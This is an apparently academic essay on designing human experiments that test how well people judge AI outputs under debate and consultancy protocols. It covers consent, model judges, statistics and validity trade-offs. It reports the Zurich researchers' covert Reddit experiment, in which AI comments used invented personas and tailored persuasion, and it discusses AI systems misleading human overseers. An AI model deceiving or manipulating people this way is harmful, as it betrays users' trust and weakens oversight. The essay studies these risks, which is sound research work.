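Rerunning a human study is expensive even when nothing goes wrong, because it needs new participants. One interviewee complained that reviewers ask researchers to try another model as if this were as easy as rerunning an AI benchmark, which can be done overnight. A small repeat study with the new model and some of the old transcripts would at least show whether the model or the judges had changed.

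### When participants no longer want the control condition

Delay can also undermine a design that worked the first time. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that this happened to its experiment on software developers (METR, 2026). Between February and June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers described each planned task, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

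This time, returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable because more developers had refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Some worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

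Random assignment doesn't solve this, because developers chose which tasks to submit before METR assigned them. If AI saves a developer 10% of the time on half of her tasks and 50% on the other half, the average saving is 30%. If she holds back half of the tasks with the 50% saving, the average for the tasks she submits falls to about 23%. METR thinks its estimates are probably too low for this reason.

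METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and a return to tasks chosen by the researchers. In most judging studies, researchers already choose the questions, so participants can't hold any back. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then be less selective about tasks but more selective about joining, and the study would lose statistical power, as between-judge designs generally do.

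Judging studies could still face METR's recruitment problem if they need a group that works without AI help. People who use AI every day may decline to take part, drop out or use it secretly, and those who remain may be unusual. A researcher should record how many people leave each group and why. She may eventually have to ask whether the group without AI is still a useful comparison, if hardly any real supervisors work without it.

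### Telling judges that the AI may mislead them

Warning a judge about deception will probably make her more suspicious. In signal detection terms, the warning should lower her criterion, so that she rejects more right answers as well as more wrong ones. It might also increase her sensitivity if it leads her to check more carefully. A study that warns its judges may therefore underestimate how easily an AI system would mislead people who have not been warned.

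Many experiments don't need to hide anything important. Judges in a debate experiment know that at least one side is wrong, as they would in a real debate between AI systems. Participants in the experiments by Carro and colleagues gave informed consent, and an ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires approved the studies, although half of the debaters argued for false statements. Consultancy experiments are harder to run openly, because a judge who learns that the adviser is wrong half the time will treat its advice differently. Disclosure conflicts most with the purpose of an experiment when researchers want to know whether people notice manipulation that they have no reason to expect.

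In *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (Horizons, 2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explains when researchers may do without consent. The study should carry only the sort of risk people face in daily life. It should address a question that no other scientific method can answer, and the answer should be valuable enough to justify the waiver. Researchers must debrief participants as soon as possible afterwards, telling them what happened and why, and let them withdraw their data. For research within a community, they also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, such as the head of a school.

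A less drastic option is to ask people to agree in advance to a study that withholds some details until the end. Judges then know that something is hidden but not that the AI may be lying. To test how much an explicit warning matters, a researcher can give it to half of the judges, give the other half only the general notice, and show both groups the same outputs. If the two groups perform alike, later studies can use the explicit warning and avoid the consent problem.

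Debriefing also protects the judges, because someone who has just accepted a false claim about surgery should not leave believing it. But letting judges withdraw their data after the debriefing can bias the results. Suppose an AI system misleads 80 of 200 judges, or 40%, and 16 of those 80 withdraw out of embarrassment, but no one else does. The study would then report that the system misled 64 of 184, or 35%. Researchers should honour withdrawal requests and report how many there were in each condition, so that readers can see how far the result could have moved.

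### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich went much further to make their experiment realistic. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they used AI to write comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports more than a thousand such comments. Nobody told the forum's users or its volunteer moderators that an AI had written the comments.

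The accounts used invented identities that suited their arguments, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Another model guessed users' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that the comments could be tailored to them. The instructions for this model, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included the false statement that the users had given informed consent.

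The researchers reported that their AI was three to six times as successful as people at changing views, according to Horizons. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. They said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

The moderators disagreed on almost every point. AI Incident Database's *META* (2025) reproduces their announcement to the forum. They said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They also complained that the researchers had switched from values-based arguments to personalised ones without consulting the ethics commission again. They pointed instead to OpenAI, which had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. That method is safer, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed her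 mind.

Outside researchers also criticised the experiment. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado calls it one of the worst violations of research ethics she has seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asks whether people will still trust that they are talking to other people on the forum. If they don't, later researchers will also find it harder to study ordinary behaviour there.

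The university at first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress, though it had formally warned the lead researcher. After Reddit threatened legal action and banned the accounts, the university said that the researchers had decided not to publish. According to 404 Media, its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. The committee now plans stricter reviews and wants to consult online communities before such experiments.

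Under Hurst's conditions, the false trauma counsellor probably meant the study was no longer low-risk, and the lack of permission from the moderators was a separate failure. She adds that a committee might not have foreseen what the AI would pretend to be. Requiring a person to approve each invented identity in advance would address that problem, but not the missing consent.

The study was more realistic than a paid experiment because people were defending their own opinions and didn't know anyone was measuring them. But even with everyone's consent, researchers would have learned little from it about whether people can judge AI outputs correctly. Contentious opinions rarely have a known correct answer, so researchers usually can't tell whether someone who changed their mind corrected a mistake or made a new one. Researchers interested in accuracy therefore gave up less than it seems by not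 running such a study.

### Model judges as a cheap alternative

Researchers who use model judges avoid recruitment and most of the delay. Kenton and colleagues used them in 2024 to reduce costs and try out more designs. They ran nine tasks with 128 questions each, using about five million calls to language models. If people judged each question three times, once after a debate, once after a consultancy and once alone, they would make 3,456 judgements, which would take about 400 hours at seven minutes each. That estimate leaves out the study's other variations, in the judge, the number of turns and the way of selecting arguments.

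Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. On the three tasks where only the debaters could read an article, judges did better with debate than when answering alone, and better still when they could read the article themselves. Results were mixed on the other tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, general knowledge and images. Debate helped slightly or not at all when the judge was somewhat weaker than the debaters.

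These judges, which included GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.5, are now old, but Kenton and colleagues suggested an explanation that would also apply to later models. Developers mostly train models to answer questions directly, which may not prepare them to judge debates. If so, a poor result could reflect that training rather than a weakness of debate, and the same debate might still help a person. Kenton and colleagues recommended comparing their results with those of human judges.

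Carro and colleagues made that comparison with the same debate materials, collecting more than 75,000 decisions from model judges and 507 from people. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after a debate, for people and for models given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
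| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < .01 |

Debate looks helpful with some models and seriously harmful with the small model Gemma. None of these results would have predicted the 16-point gain for people. Testing many models doesn't solve this, because an average over models isn't an estimate for people either.

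The models probably knew many of the answers from their training data, so they had less to learn from a debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Hiding a text from the judge makes models and people more alike, because neither can know the answer beforehand. But hidden-text tasks largely test whether debaters find the right evidence, so they may be the least useful for studying how people reason, even though model judges resemble people most on them.

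Carro and colleagues also tried to give the models human-like misconceptions by telling them to hold a true or false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy before debate was then near 50%, much closer to people's, but the models still did not respond to debate as people did. After a debate, Claude's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. With a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. The instructions told each model to stay true to its perspective but revise it for good reasons, so these differences may partly reflect how each model balanced the two demands.

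Results about groups did not carry over well from people to models either. Voting had helped people and discussion had added little, but with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, majority voting raised accuracy only from 50.5% to 53.8%, which was not significant. Discussion improved the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models (58.3% to 64.3%, p = .006). It slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of copies, though this could be chance. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of them adds less than its size suggests.

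*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers another reason why judges differ, which is how often they check claims. In three of the five pairs of models, adding a critic helped, and the share of incorrect answers that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, judges became much less likely to check claims once a critic joined, and tended to repeat its objections as testimony. Only a study with people can measure how often they would check.

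Model judges are still useful for pilots. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues proposed using AI agents as trial participants to find badly designed tasks and unintended shortcuts before paying people. If a model answers a question correctly without reading the debate, the question may be too easy. Liu and colleagues used models to screen their rhetorical tricks. But a researcher who drops every design that fails with models could discard one that would have worked with people.

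### Combining human and model verdicts

Model verdicts can also make a small human study more precise without replacing it. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, a researcher collects model verdicts on a large set of cases and both human and model verdicts on a small one. She then calculates

estimate = mean model verdict on the large set + mean (human − model) on the small set

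A verdict counts as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model is right on 70% of the large set. On the small set, the model is right 71% of the time and people are right 60% of the time. The correction is 60 − 71 = −11 points, so the estimate of human accuracy is 70 − 11 = 59%. The model doesn't have to be as accurate as people, because the small set measures the difference between them.

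The gain in precision depends on how often people and the model disagree. If the two sets are separate and the cases are independent, the standard error follows from

SE² = variance of model verdicts ÷ *N* + variance of (human − model) ÷ *n*

where *N* is the size of the large set and *n* is the size of the small one. Take 200 human verdicts, 10,000 model verdicts and human accuracy near 60%. People and the model disagree on 12% of cases, with each side right in half of these, so the model has no net lean. Its verdicts then have a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the human–model differences have a variance of 0.12. This gives

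SE = √(0.24/10,000 + 0.12/200) ≈ 2.5 points

The 200 human verdicts alone would give a standard error of √(0.24/200), or about 3.5 points. To reach 2.5 points without the model, the researcher would need about 385 human verdicts. The method saves her 185 verdicts, which would cost around $15,000 as expert reviews at $83 each, or a few hundred dollars with crowd workers.

More model verdicts would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the small set of 200 human verdicts. Even with unlimited model verdicts, the estimate would only be as precise as one from 400 human verdicts alone. Reducing disagreement between the model and the human judges would help much more.

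| Disagreement between people and model | Standard error | Equivalent number of human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1.8 points | 741 |
| 12% | 2.5 points | 385 |
| 24% | 3.5 points | 196 |
| 36% | 4.3 points | 132 |

When disagreement exceeds about 24%, this simple version is worse than ignoring the model. A refined version largely removes that risk by giving the model's verdicts less weight when they predict people's verdicts poorly.

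A very accurate model can be a poor guide to how people judge. After debates, GPT-5.2 was right 90.4% of the time and people 57.6%. If those rates held on the same cases, the model and people would disagree on at least 33% of them. At best, adding the model's verdicts would make 200 human verdicts as informative as about 220. A less accurate model that made the same mistakes as people would be more useful.

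The large set also needs many different questions, since extra model verdicts on the same few questions don't make up for a small sample. To estimate accuracy, the researcher needs a correct answer for every case in both sets, which is easy to get for programs with automatic tests but expensive for specialist questions. She doesn't need correct answers if she only wants to know how often people accept the AI's answer.

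Each protocol needs its own human verdicts. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 21 points more accurate than people after debate and about 28 points more accurate after consultancy. Using the debate correction for both protocols would have overestimated people's accuracy after consultancy by about 7 points. A new debater or a different group of judges also requires a new small set of human verdicts, though the researcher can keep the same procedure.

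Above all, the small set must be a random sample of the cases the estimate covers. Jain and colleagues gave people the sentences on which their model was least consistent. This was a sensible way to divide the work, but people's verdicts on those sentences could not correct the model's verdicts on the others. Choosing cases for convenience can cause the same error. Suppose half the debates are short and half are long, and the model is 5 points more accurate than people on short debates and 20 points more accurate on long ones. If the researcher collects human verdicts only on short debates because they are cheaper to judge, she will subtract 5 points instead of 12.5. Her estimate will be 7.5 points too high, however many model verdicts she adds.

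## Deciding which requirement gives way

Adding model verdicts makes a budget go further, but the researcher still has to choose what to spend it on. Researchers want findings that hold for many kinds of people, precise measurement of behaviour, and a realistic setting. The social psychologist Joseph McGrath argued in *Dilemmatics* (1981) that no single study can maximise all three, because improving one weakens at least one of the others.

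Suppose a researcher moves an online experiment into a company, where reviewers check real AI outputs at their own desks. The setting is now real, but she can no longer give everyone the same outputs, and her sample has shrunk to the dozen people who do that job. McGrath (1989) argued that research choices in general involve criteria that are all valuable but that nobody can maximise all at once.

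*A New Way to Think About Internal and External Validity* disputes part of this. It argues that the trade-off between isolating a cause and generalising from it is false in the senses that matter most, because focusing on the underlying theory improves both. For example, if debate works by exposing evidence that the other side has hidden, a researcher can test that mechanism in a controlled experiment and also predict where debate will help. This is a good reason to look for mechanisms, but it doesn't reduce the cost of expert judges.

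### Whether a study has to resemble the world

Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) objects to the habit of dismissing laboratory studies because they are artificial. Many of these studies were never meant to predict what happens outside the laboratory. Mook describes four good reasons for an artificial setting. A researcher may want to find out whether something can happen at all, test what a theory predicts for the laboratory, show that an effect is strong by producing it under conditions that ought to prevent it, or create conditions that don't exist anywhere else.

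One of his examples is Harry Harlow's work with infant monkeys, which clung to a cloth-covered dummy even when a bare wire one supplied the milk. Wild monkeys never encounter such dummies, but the result still counted against the theory that infants love their mothers because mothers provide food. Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) argued similarly in *Beyond External Validity* that when consumer research aims to test a theory, external validity matters less than other kinds of validity.

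Tal Yarkoni argues in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022) that psychologists draw conclusions much broader than the conditions they sampled. He discusses a large replication project on whether describing a face makes people worse at recognising it later. Around 2,000 people took part, but they all watched the same video of a robbery, so the result is precise for that video but is weak evidence about other faces and crimes.

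Herbert Clark had made much the same complaint about research on words. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* shows how the problem affects the titles of papers. Most researchers would prefer to report that a brain region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs, instead of naming the six words they tested.

Mook asks whether a study has to resemble the world, and he answers that it depends on the study's purpose. Yarkoni asks a different question, whether the stated conclusion fits the conditions the researcher sampled. If an obfuscated argument in a physics debate misleads a dozen careful judges, a paper reporting that such arguments can mislead careful judges satisfies both. A paper with the same data but the title "People cannot judge debates" would fail Yarkoni's test, and nothing in Mook's article would justify that conclusion.

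Yarkoni's critics doubt that sampling more conditions is the way to support a general claim. Lakens, Tunç and Tunç (2022), in *There is no generalizability crisis*, point out that nobody can define, and therefore sample from, the full set of ways to operationalize a psychological concept. *Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) adds that people behave differently once they know more, so past observations are a poor guide unless a theory explains them. This applies strongly to judges of AI outputs, who keep learning about AI. Still, someone choosing between two protocols next month may have no good theory to rely on, in which case the best she can do is test both under varied conditions.

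Realism involves more than appearance. According to *External validity is more than skin deep* (1982), generalising from an experiment depends on the meaning people give to the setting and to their actions in it. A judge who works on a plain web page but believes that a patient will act on her verdict may behave more like a real reviewer than one who works in a perfect copy of a clinic but thinks she is playing a game.

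### Priorities for different claims

Reiss, a philosopher of science, argues that treating the problem as one of external validity encourages poor reasoning about the setting researchers care about, because it tempts them to start from a finished study and ask how widely its result applies. It is better to write down the claim about the real setting first, then ask what evidence would support it. In studies of oversight, the claim is usually that a failure is possible, that one protocol works better than another, that errors occur at a certain rate in use, or that a premise of a safety case holds.

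Showing that a failure is possible takes very little data. Suppose 10 of 12 judges pick the wrong answer after a debate. If they were guessing, at least 10 would be wrong less than 2% of the time. The question needn't be typical, and it doesn't matter how often an AI system would argue this way. Conditions that favour the judges make the finding stronger, since people who fail with unlimited time will probably also fail in a hurry. But the researcher has to rule out uninteresting explanations, such as a wrong answer key or an incompetent honest debater. For a claim about debate, the opponent must also be free to reply, unlike the scripted opponents in the study by Liu and colleagues.

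Artificial conditions often do no harm to a comparison of two protocols if they are the same for both. *Of Course I Wouldn't Do That in Real Life* explains when they do cause harm. Lew and colleagues imagine a phone game in which the monsters depend on the player's location. Players might find this feature pointless in a laboratory made up to look like a park, although they would enjoy it in a real park. The laboratory is the same with and without the feature, but it changes how much the feature adds. A three-minute limit could distort a comparison of debate with consultancy in the same way. Judges would have equal time under both, but a debate usually contains more to read, so the limit would hurt debate more.

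Artificiality is a bigger problem when only one condition is artificial. Lew and colleagues give the example of an advertising study that adds polished banners to an amateurish shopping site. The banners would distract people because they look out of place, and the researcher might blame advertising in general. Similarly, if one protocol uses a live chat and the other a finished transcript, the researcher can't attribute a difference in results to the protocol.

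Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) argue in *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* that random assignment alone doesn't justify a causal claim. Researchers also need construct validity, which means that the materials represent what the researcher says they do. If the "consultancy" in an experiment is a weak adviser who gets only one short turn, researchers learn little about consultancy from a win for debate.

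A claim about the error rate in use reverses these priorities. It needs no comparison group, but the outputs, judges and working conditions have to be a fair sample of the real ones, and the study needs a way to find the errors that reviewers missed. If 2% of the outputs that reviewers accept are wrong, estimating that figure to within one percentage point means checking about 750 accepted outputs. A sample of this month's work shows how people perform now, not how they would perform after years of practice, and an expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues wished that studies would treat these as separate questions.

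A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One of its premises might be that reviewers reject at least 90% of the wrong outputs an AI system could produce when trying to mislead them. The AI may find the errors that reviewers are worst at catching, so their average rejection rate on ordinary errors won't support this premise. The experiment needs the strongest adversary available and judges no better than the real reviewers. The lower confidence limit on the rejection rate must also be above 90%, which takes nearly 200 independent judgements of wrong outputs if the true rate is 95%.

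The researcher can relax realism here only in ways that make the test harder for the judges, such as giving them less time or a stronger liar. Including more wrong outputs than usual saves money, but it probably makes the test easier by keeping judges more alert than they would be at work, so a pass could be misleading.

Researchers might also use this approach to test stability, another premise of scalable oversight that AISI mentions. A method is stable if a small change in the input doesn't produce a drastically different output. Proving this for a given method may be impossible, so AISI asks for experiments with people. A researcher could reword a debate in trivial ways, show each version to a different group and measure how much the verdicts differ.

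In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argue that a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one, because they expect alignment to get harder as AI systems advance.

| Claim | Fixed minimums | Can be relaxed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A failure is possible | Correct answer key, competent honest side, no trivial explanation | Typical questions, realistic error rate, large sample | One clear case is enough |
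| One protocol beats another | Random assignment, same questions and AI, strong alternative, many questions and judgements | Realistic error rate, expert judges | Shared artificial features often cancel out |
| Errors occur at a given rate in use | Fair sample of outputs, judges and conditions, and a check for missed errors | Comparison group, tight control | The claim is about what normally happens |
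| A safety-case premise holds | Strong adversary, judges no better than the real ones, lower confidence limit above the required level | Realism, where this makes the test harder | A false pass is the costly mistake |

### What realism costs in precision

For comparisons, the researcher can put realism and sample size on the same scale:

total error² = (gap between study and target)² + sampling error²

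The gap is the difference between the effect in the study's setting and the effect in the setting the claim is about. It stays the same however many judges take part. The sampling error is the standard error of the estimate, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The square root of the sum of their squares is the typical distance between the study's estimate and the true effect in the setting the claim is about.

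Suppose a researcher has $30,000 to compare two protocols and wants to make a claim about expert reviewers. She can buy 6,000 judgements from crowd workers at $5 each or 300 from experts at $100 each. With two equal groups and accuracy around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points for the crowd study and 5.7 for the expert study. The smallest difference each study could detect with 80% power is about 3.5 points for the crowd study and 16 for the expert study.

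If the experts match the target exactly, the expert study has no gap, and its total error is 5.7 points. The crowd study is still more accurate as long as its gap is smaller than

√(5.7² − 1.3²) ≈ 5.5 points

Crowd workers can be much less accurate than experts without changing the measured effect of debate. If experts score 80% with consultancy and 85% with debate, and crowd workers score 60% and 65%, both studies measure an effect of 5 points. The difference in accuracy matters only if debate helps one group more than the other.

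The break-even point depends on the budget.

| Budget | Standard error, crowd study | Standard error, expert study | Gap at which they are equally accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,500 | 2.5 points | 11.3 points | 11.0 points |
| $30,000 | 1.3 points | 5.7 points | 5.5 points |
| $120,000 | 0.6 points | 2.8 points | 2.8 points |

A researcher with little money should usually buy more crowd judgements, because a small expert study is so noisy that even a badly matched crowd study could be closer to the truth. As the budget grows, the mismatch becomes the larger part of the crowd study's error, and the money is better spent on realism.

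These figures treat the judgements as independent, so the real standard errors would be larger. For example, if both studies use the same 100 questions and the effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard errors rise to 2.4 and 6.0 points. The break-even gap remains 5.5 points, because variation between questions adds the same amount to both squared standard errors.

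A researcher who only has to choose a protocol can tolerate a larger gap between crowd workers and experts than one who needs an accurate estimate. If crowd workers do 12 points better with debate than with the other protocol, debate's advantage would have to be around 12 points smaller for experts before they did equally well with both. With a smaller gap, the researcher would overestimate how much debate helps experts but would still be right to choose it.

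### Estimating the gap

The gap is usually unknown, because researchers who already knew the effect on experts wouldn't need the study. They can estimate it with a bridging study, in which crowd workers and experts judge the same materials. Within each group, some judges use one protocol and some use the other. If debate raises crowd workers' accuracy by 9 points and experts' by 4, the estimated gap is 5 points.

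The estimate is rough if the expert sample is small. With 4,000 crowd judgements and 100 expert ones, which cost $30,000 together at the prices above, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points and the 95% confidence interval extends about 19 points either way. Such a study would detect the gap if debate helped crowd workers and seriously harmed experts, but it couldn't distinguish a gap of 5 points from none. Subtracting the estimated gap from the crowd result doesn't help either, because 9 − (9 − 4) gives back the experts' 4 points.

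Bridging data are more useful if the researcher has some idea how large such gaps tend to be. Suppose earlier studies suggest the gap is typically about 5 points and equally likely to go either way. She can then average the crowd and expert results, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected total error. The table shows the expected total error for several ways of dividing the $30,000.

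| Crowd judgements | Expert judgements | Expected total error |
|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 5.2 points |
| 4,000 | 100 | 4.6 points |
| 1,200 | 240 | 4.3 points |
| 0 | 300 | 5.7 points |

A mixture does better than either group alone, and most of the money should go to experts. If the typical gap were only 2 points, it would be best to spend everything on crowd workers.

Laboratories could learn the typical size of the gap by adding a small group of experts to every crowd study. Averaging five gap estimates, each with a standard error of 10 points, gives a standard error of about 4.5, and a few more studies would also show how much the gap varies. This doesn't require a special programme, but every laboratory has to keep its materials and publish the expert results separately. Without such a record, a researcher can work out how large the gap would have to be to change her conclusion, then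 ask people who know the real reviewers whether a gap of that size is plausible.

### Spreading the requirements over several studies

No single study can meet every requirement, so researchers can divide the requirements between several. Irving and Askell's plan to work up from synthetic tasks saves money, because a protocol that fails on a cheap task never reaches the expensive ones. They also point out that when people play the AI, debaters have to become good at each new task before the judges' results mean anything, so a researcher who changes tasks may have to retrain the debaters or find new ones.

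I think the biggest danger of this approach is dropping a protocol that works. If a protocol must show a significant benefit in each of four studies, and each study has 80% power, a protocol that helps has only a 41% chance of passing all four (0.8⁴). It might also fail on the synthetic task for reasons that wouldn't matter in later studies. A safer rule is to drop a protocol early only when there is good evidence that it doesn't help. The studies also leave out the most realistic questions, which have no answer key.

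McGrath's remedy was to use several methods with different weaknesses. One group might study debate with crowd workers and hidden stories, another with programmers and real code, and a third with a company's reviewers and outputs the researchers don't control. If debate helps in all three, the choice of judges or questions in any one study can't explain the result. The studies can run at the same time, which matters when models change every few months.

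When parallel studies give different results, as the QuALITY studies by Parrish and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues did, nobody can tell which of the many differences in design was responsible. Parallel studies can also share a weakness. If all three use advisers that weren't trained to mislead, their agreement is no evidence that the result holds for advisers that were.

*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem affects most of social science. Its example is research on whether groups perform better than the same number of people working alone. After a century of experiments, some studies find that groups do better because members share information and correct errors, while others find that they do worse because of loafing or conflict. Each study tested its own hypothesis and set the task, pay, time allowed and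 other conditions in its own way. The paper argues that a later review can't combine results from studies that weren't designed to be comparable.

Their alternative is integrative experiment design. Researchers first list the ways experiments on a question could differ, including details that no theory mentions. Each combination of these details with a type of participant is a point in a "design space". The researchers run the experiment at many points, model how the effect changes between them, and test the model's predictions at new points.

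For debate, the details might include three types of question, three lengths of argument, three time limits, three debating models, two levels of judge training and two error rates, which makes 324 combinations. The researcher doesn't need a full sample at each one, because every judgement contributes to the estimate of the average effect. Suppose the effect of debate varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 10 points. If she spreads 6,000 judgements over 40 randomly chosen combinations, the standard error of the average effect rises from 1.3 to about 2.0 points. If she uses only one combination, her result will typically be about 10 points away from the average over all 324, but she will still report a standard error of 1.3, which is the problem Yarkoni describes.

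*Getting lost in an infinite design space is no solution* (2024) replies that setting up such a space may be uninformative, inefficient or even impossible, and that well-chosen diagnostic experiments are better. The list of details can always be extended, and any detail that nobody thought of stays constant as before. An average over combinations that no company would use isn't very useful either. Researchers may also fix the list before they know which experiments are worth running.

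These objections seem weaker for oversight than for psychology in general. A company chooses the length of its debates and the training of its reviewers, so researchers can fix those details at sensible values. This leaves them only a few things to vary, such as the subject of the question and the debating style of the next model, which the company can't control.

A researcher can spend her budget in stages by running a pilot and then a main study with sequential stopping, which means she checks the results at planned points and stops if they are already clear. A pilot with a few dozen judges shows whether people understand the instructions and whether the questions are too easy. The main study needs a stricter significance threshold, because testing twice at the usual 5% level raises the false positive rate to about 8%. The statistician Stuart Pocock's rule uses a threshold of about 2.9%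 at each of two looks.

If the true rates are 60% and 70%, a study with no early look needs 353 judgements in each group. With Pocock's rule and a first look at 196 judgements per group, it needs up to 392. It stops at the first look 46% of the time and uses about 300 judgements per group on average, which is a modest saving. To stop at the first look, the observed difference has to be at least 10.4 points, so every study that stops early in favour of the better protocol overstates the true difference of 10 points.

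Sequential stopping reduces the sample size a study needs but doesn't make the study more realistic. A pilot could widen the gap between study and target if the researcher adjusts the protocol until it works well with the judges she happens to have. Including a few of the real reviewers in the pilot helps, even if they are too few to give a usable estimate.

### Recording what was given up

Clinical researchers can make such choices explicit with PRECIS-2, a tool that Kirsty Loudon and colleagues published in 2015. It describes a trial on nine scales from 1 to 5, where 1 means ideal conditions, suited to testing whether a treatment can work, and 5 means conditions like those of ordinary care, suited to testing whether it does work there. The team scores each scale while planning the trial and plots the scores on a wheel, which makes disagreements and mismatches easy to see. The last column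 adapts the scales to experiments on how people judge AI outputs.

| PRECIS-2 scale | In a clinical trial | In a judging experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Are the patients like those who would get the treatment? | Are the judges like the real reviewers? |
| Recruitment | How much extra effort goes into finding them? | Do they join through their job, or through an advertisement and a bonus? |
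| Setting | Is it an ordinary clinic? | Do judges have their usual screens, tools and interruptions? |
| Organisation | Does the trial add staff or training? | Do judges get training the company wouldn't provide? |
| Delivery | How strictly must staff follow the protocol? | Is the format of the debate fixed? |
| Adherence | Does anyone make patients take the treatment? | Must judges read everything, or can they skip parts? |
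| Follow-up | Are there extra visits and tests? | Are there extra questions, such as a confidence rating before the debate? |
| Main outcome | Does it matter to patients? | Does it measure errors that would reach users? |
| Main analysis | Does it include everyone? | Does it include careless judges and dropouts? |

PRECIS-2 is for trials of treatments, so a research team would have to add scales for questions, AI behaviour and error rate. The scores are also matters of opinion, and adding them up would be a mistake. A study with an unrealistic error rate could score 5 on every other scale and still be useless for estimating how many errors reviewers miss at work. A low score is a fault only if the study's claim depends on that requirement.

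Preregistration means publishing a study's plan before collecting data. Researchers mostly use it to commit to a main test, a sample size and exclusion rules. They could also state which requirement they are giving up and in which direction this will probably move the result. The plan should include the setting the claim is about and how large a gap would overturn the conclusion. It could even include the sentence they will publish for each possible result. That would settle the choice between a modest and an ambitious title before anyone knows which would attract more attention.

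List, an economist at the University of Chicago, wants every study to report four things relevant to external validity: how the participants came to take part, how many dropped out, how natural the task and setting were, and whether the result would hold on a larger scale. In a judging experiment, the researcher will know how many dropped out only at the end, but can describe the other three in advance.

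### One study from claim to sample size

Suppose a company employs reviewers to check a model's answers to questions about law and medicine. An automated filter sends them suspicious answers, about 15% of which turn out to be wrong. The company wants to know whether its reviewers would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones if a second copy of the model argued against each answer. Because the experiment tests whether one protocol beats another, it must have random assignment, identical questions and a strong alternative protocol, which here is open consultancy.

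The researcher collects 650 exam questions with two possible answers and lets the model choose. Assume that it is wrong on 10% of them, that 2% of the official answers are wrong, and that the two kinds of error are unrelated. About 64 of the model's answers will then be real errors, and another 12 or so will look like errors only because the official answer is wrong. Since roughly one in six of the apparent errors is not real, she pays specialists $60 each to recheck all 75 or so, at a cost of $4,500. She doesn't recheck the answers that match the official ones, because fewer than one in 400 of them will be wrong. She keeps 60 real errors and 60 right answers. Exam questions are cleaner than the ones the company receives, so she has given up some realism to have an answer key.

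Judges in both groups read the same opening case for the model's answer. In the debate group, an opponent replies and the first side responds. In the consultancy group, the adviser continues for the same number of words, so the amount of reading can't explain a difference between the groups. The researcher uses best-of-16 sampling for every turn, as Khan and colleagues did. A win for debate in this study wouldn't support a safety case, because the study doesn't test the strongest adversary, a model trained against the judges.

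Half of the answers in the experiment are wrong, and the judges know this. If only 15% were wrong, as at the company, the researcher would need more than three times as many judgements in total to get the same number of judgements of wrong answers. She reports how often judges reject wrong answers and how often they reject right ones, but she can't say how many errors would get past reviewers at work.

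The judges are online workers who get 24 minutes of training and then read eight transcripts at about seven minutes each. Each judge uses only one protocol, to avoid carry-over. At $15 an hour plus a platform fee of one third, a judge costs about $27.

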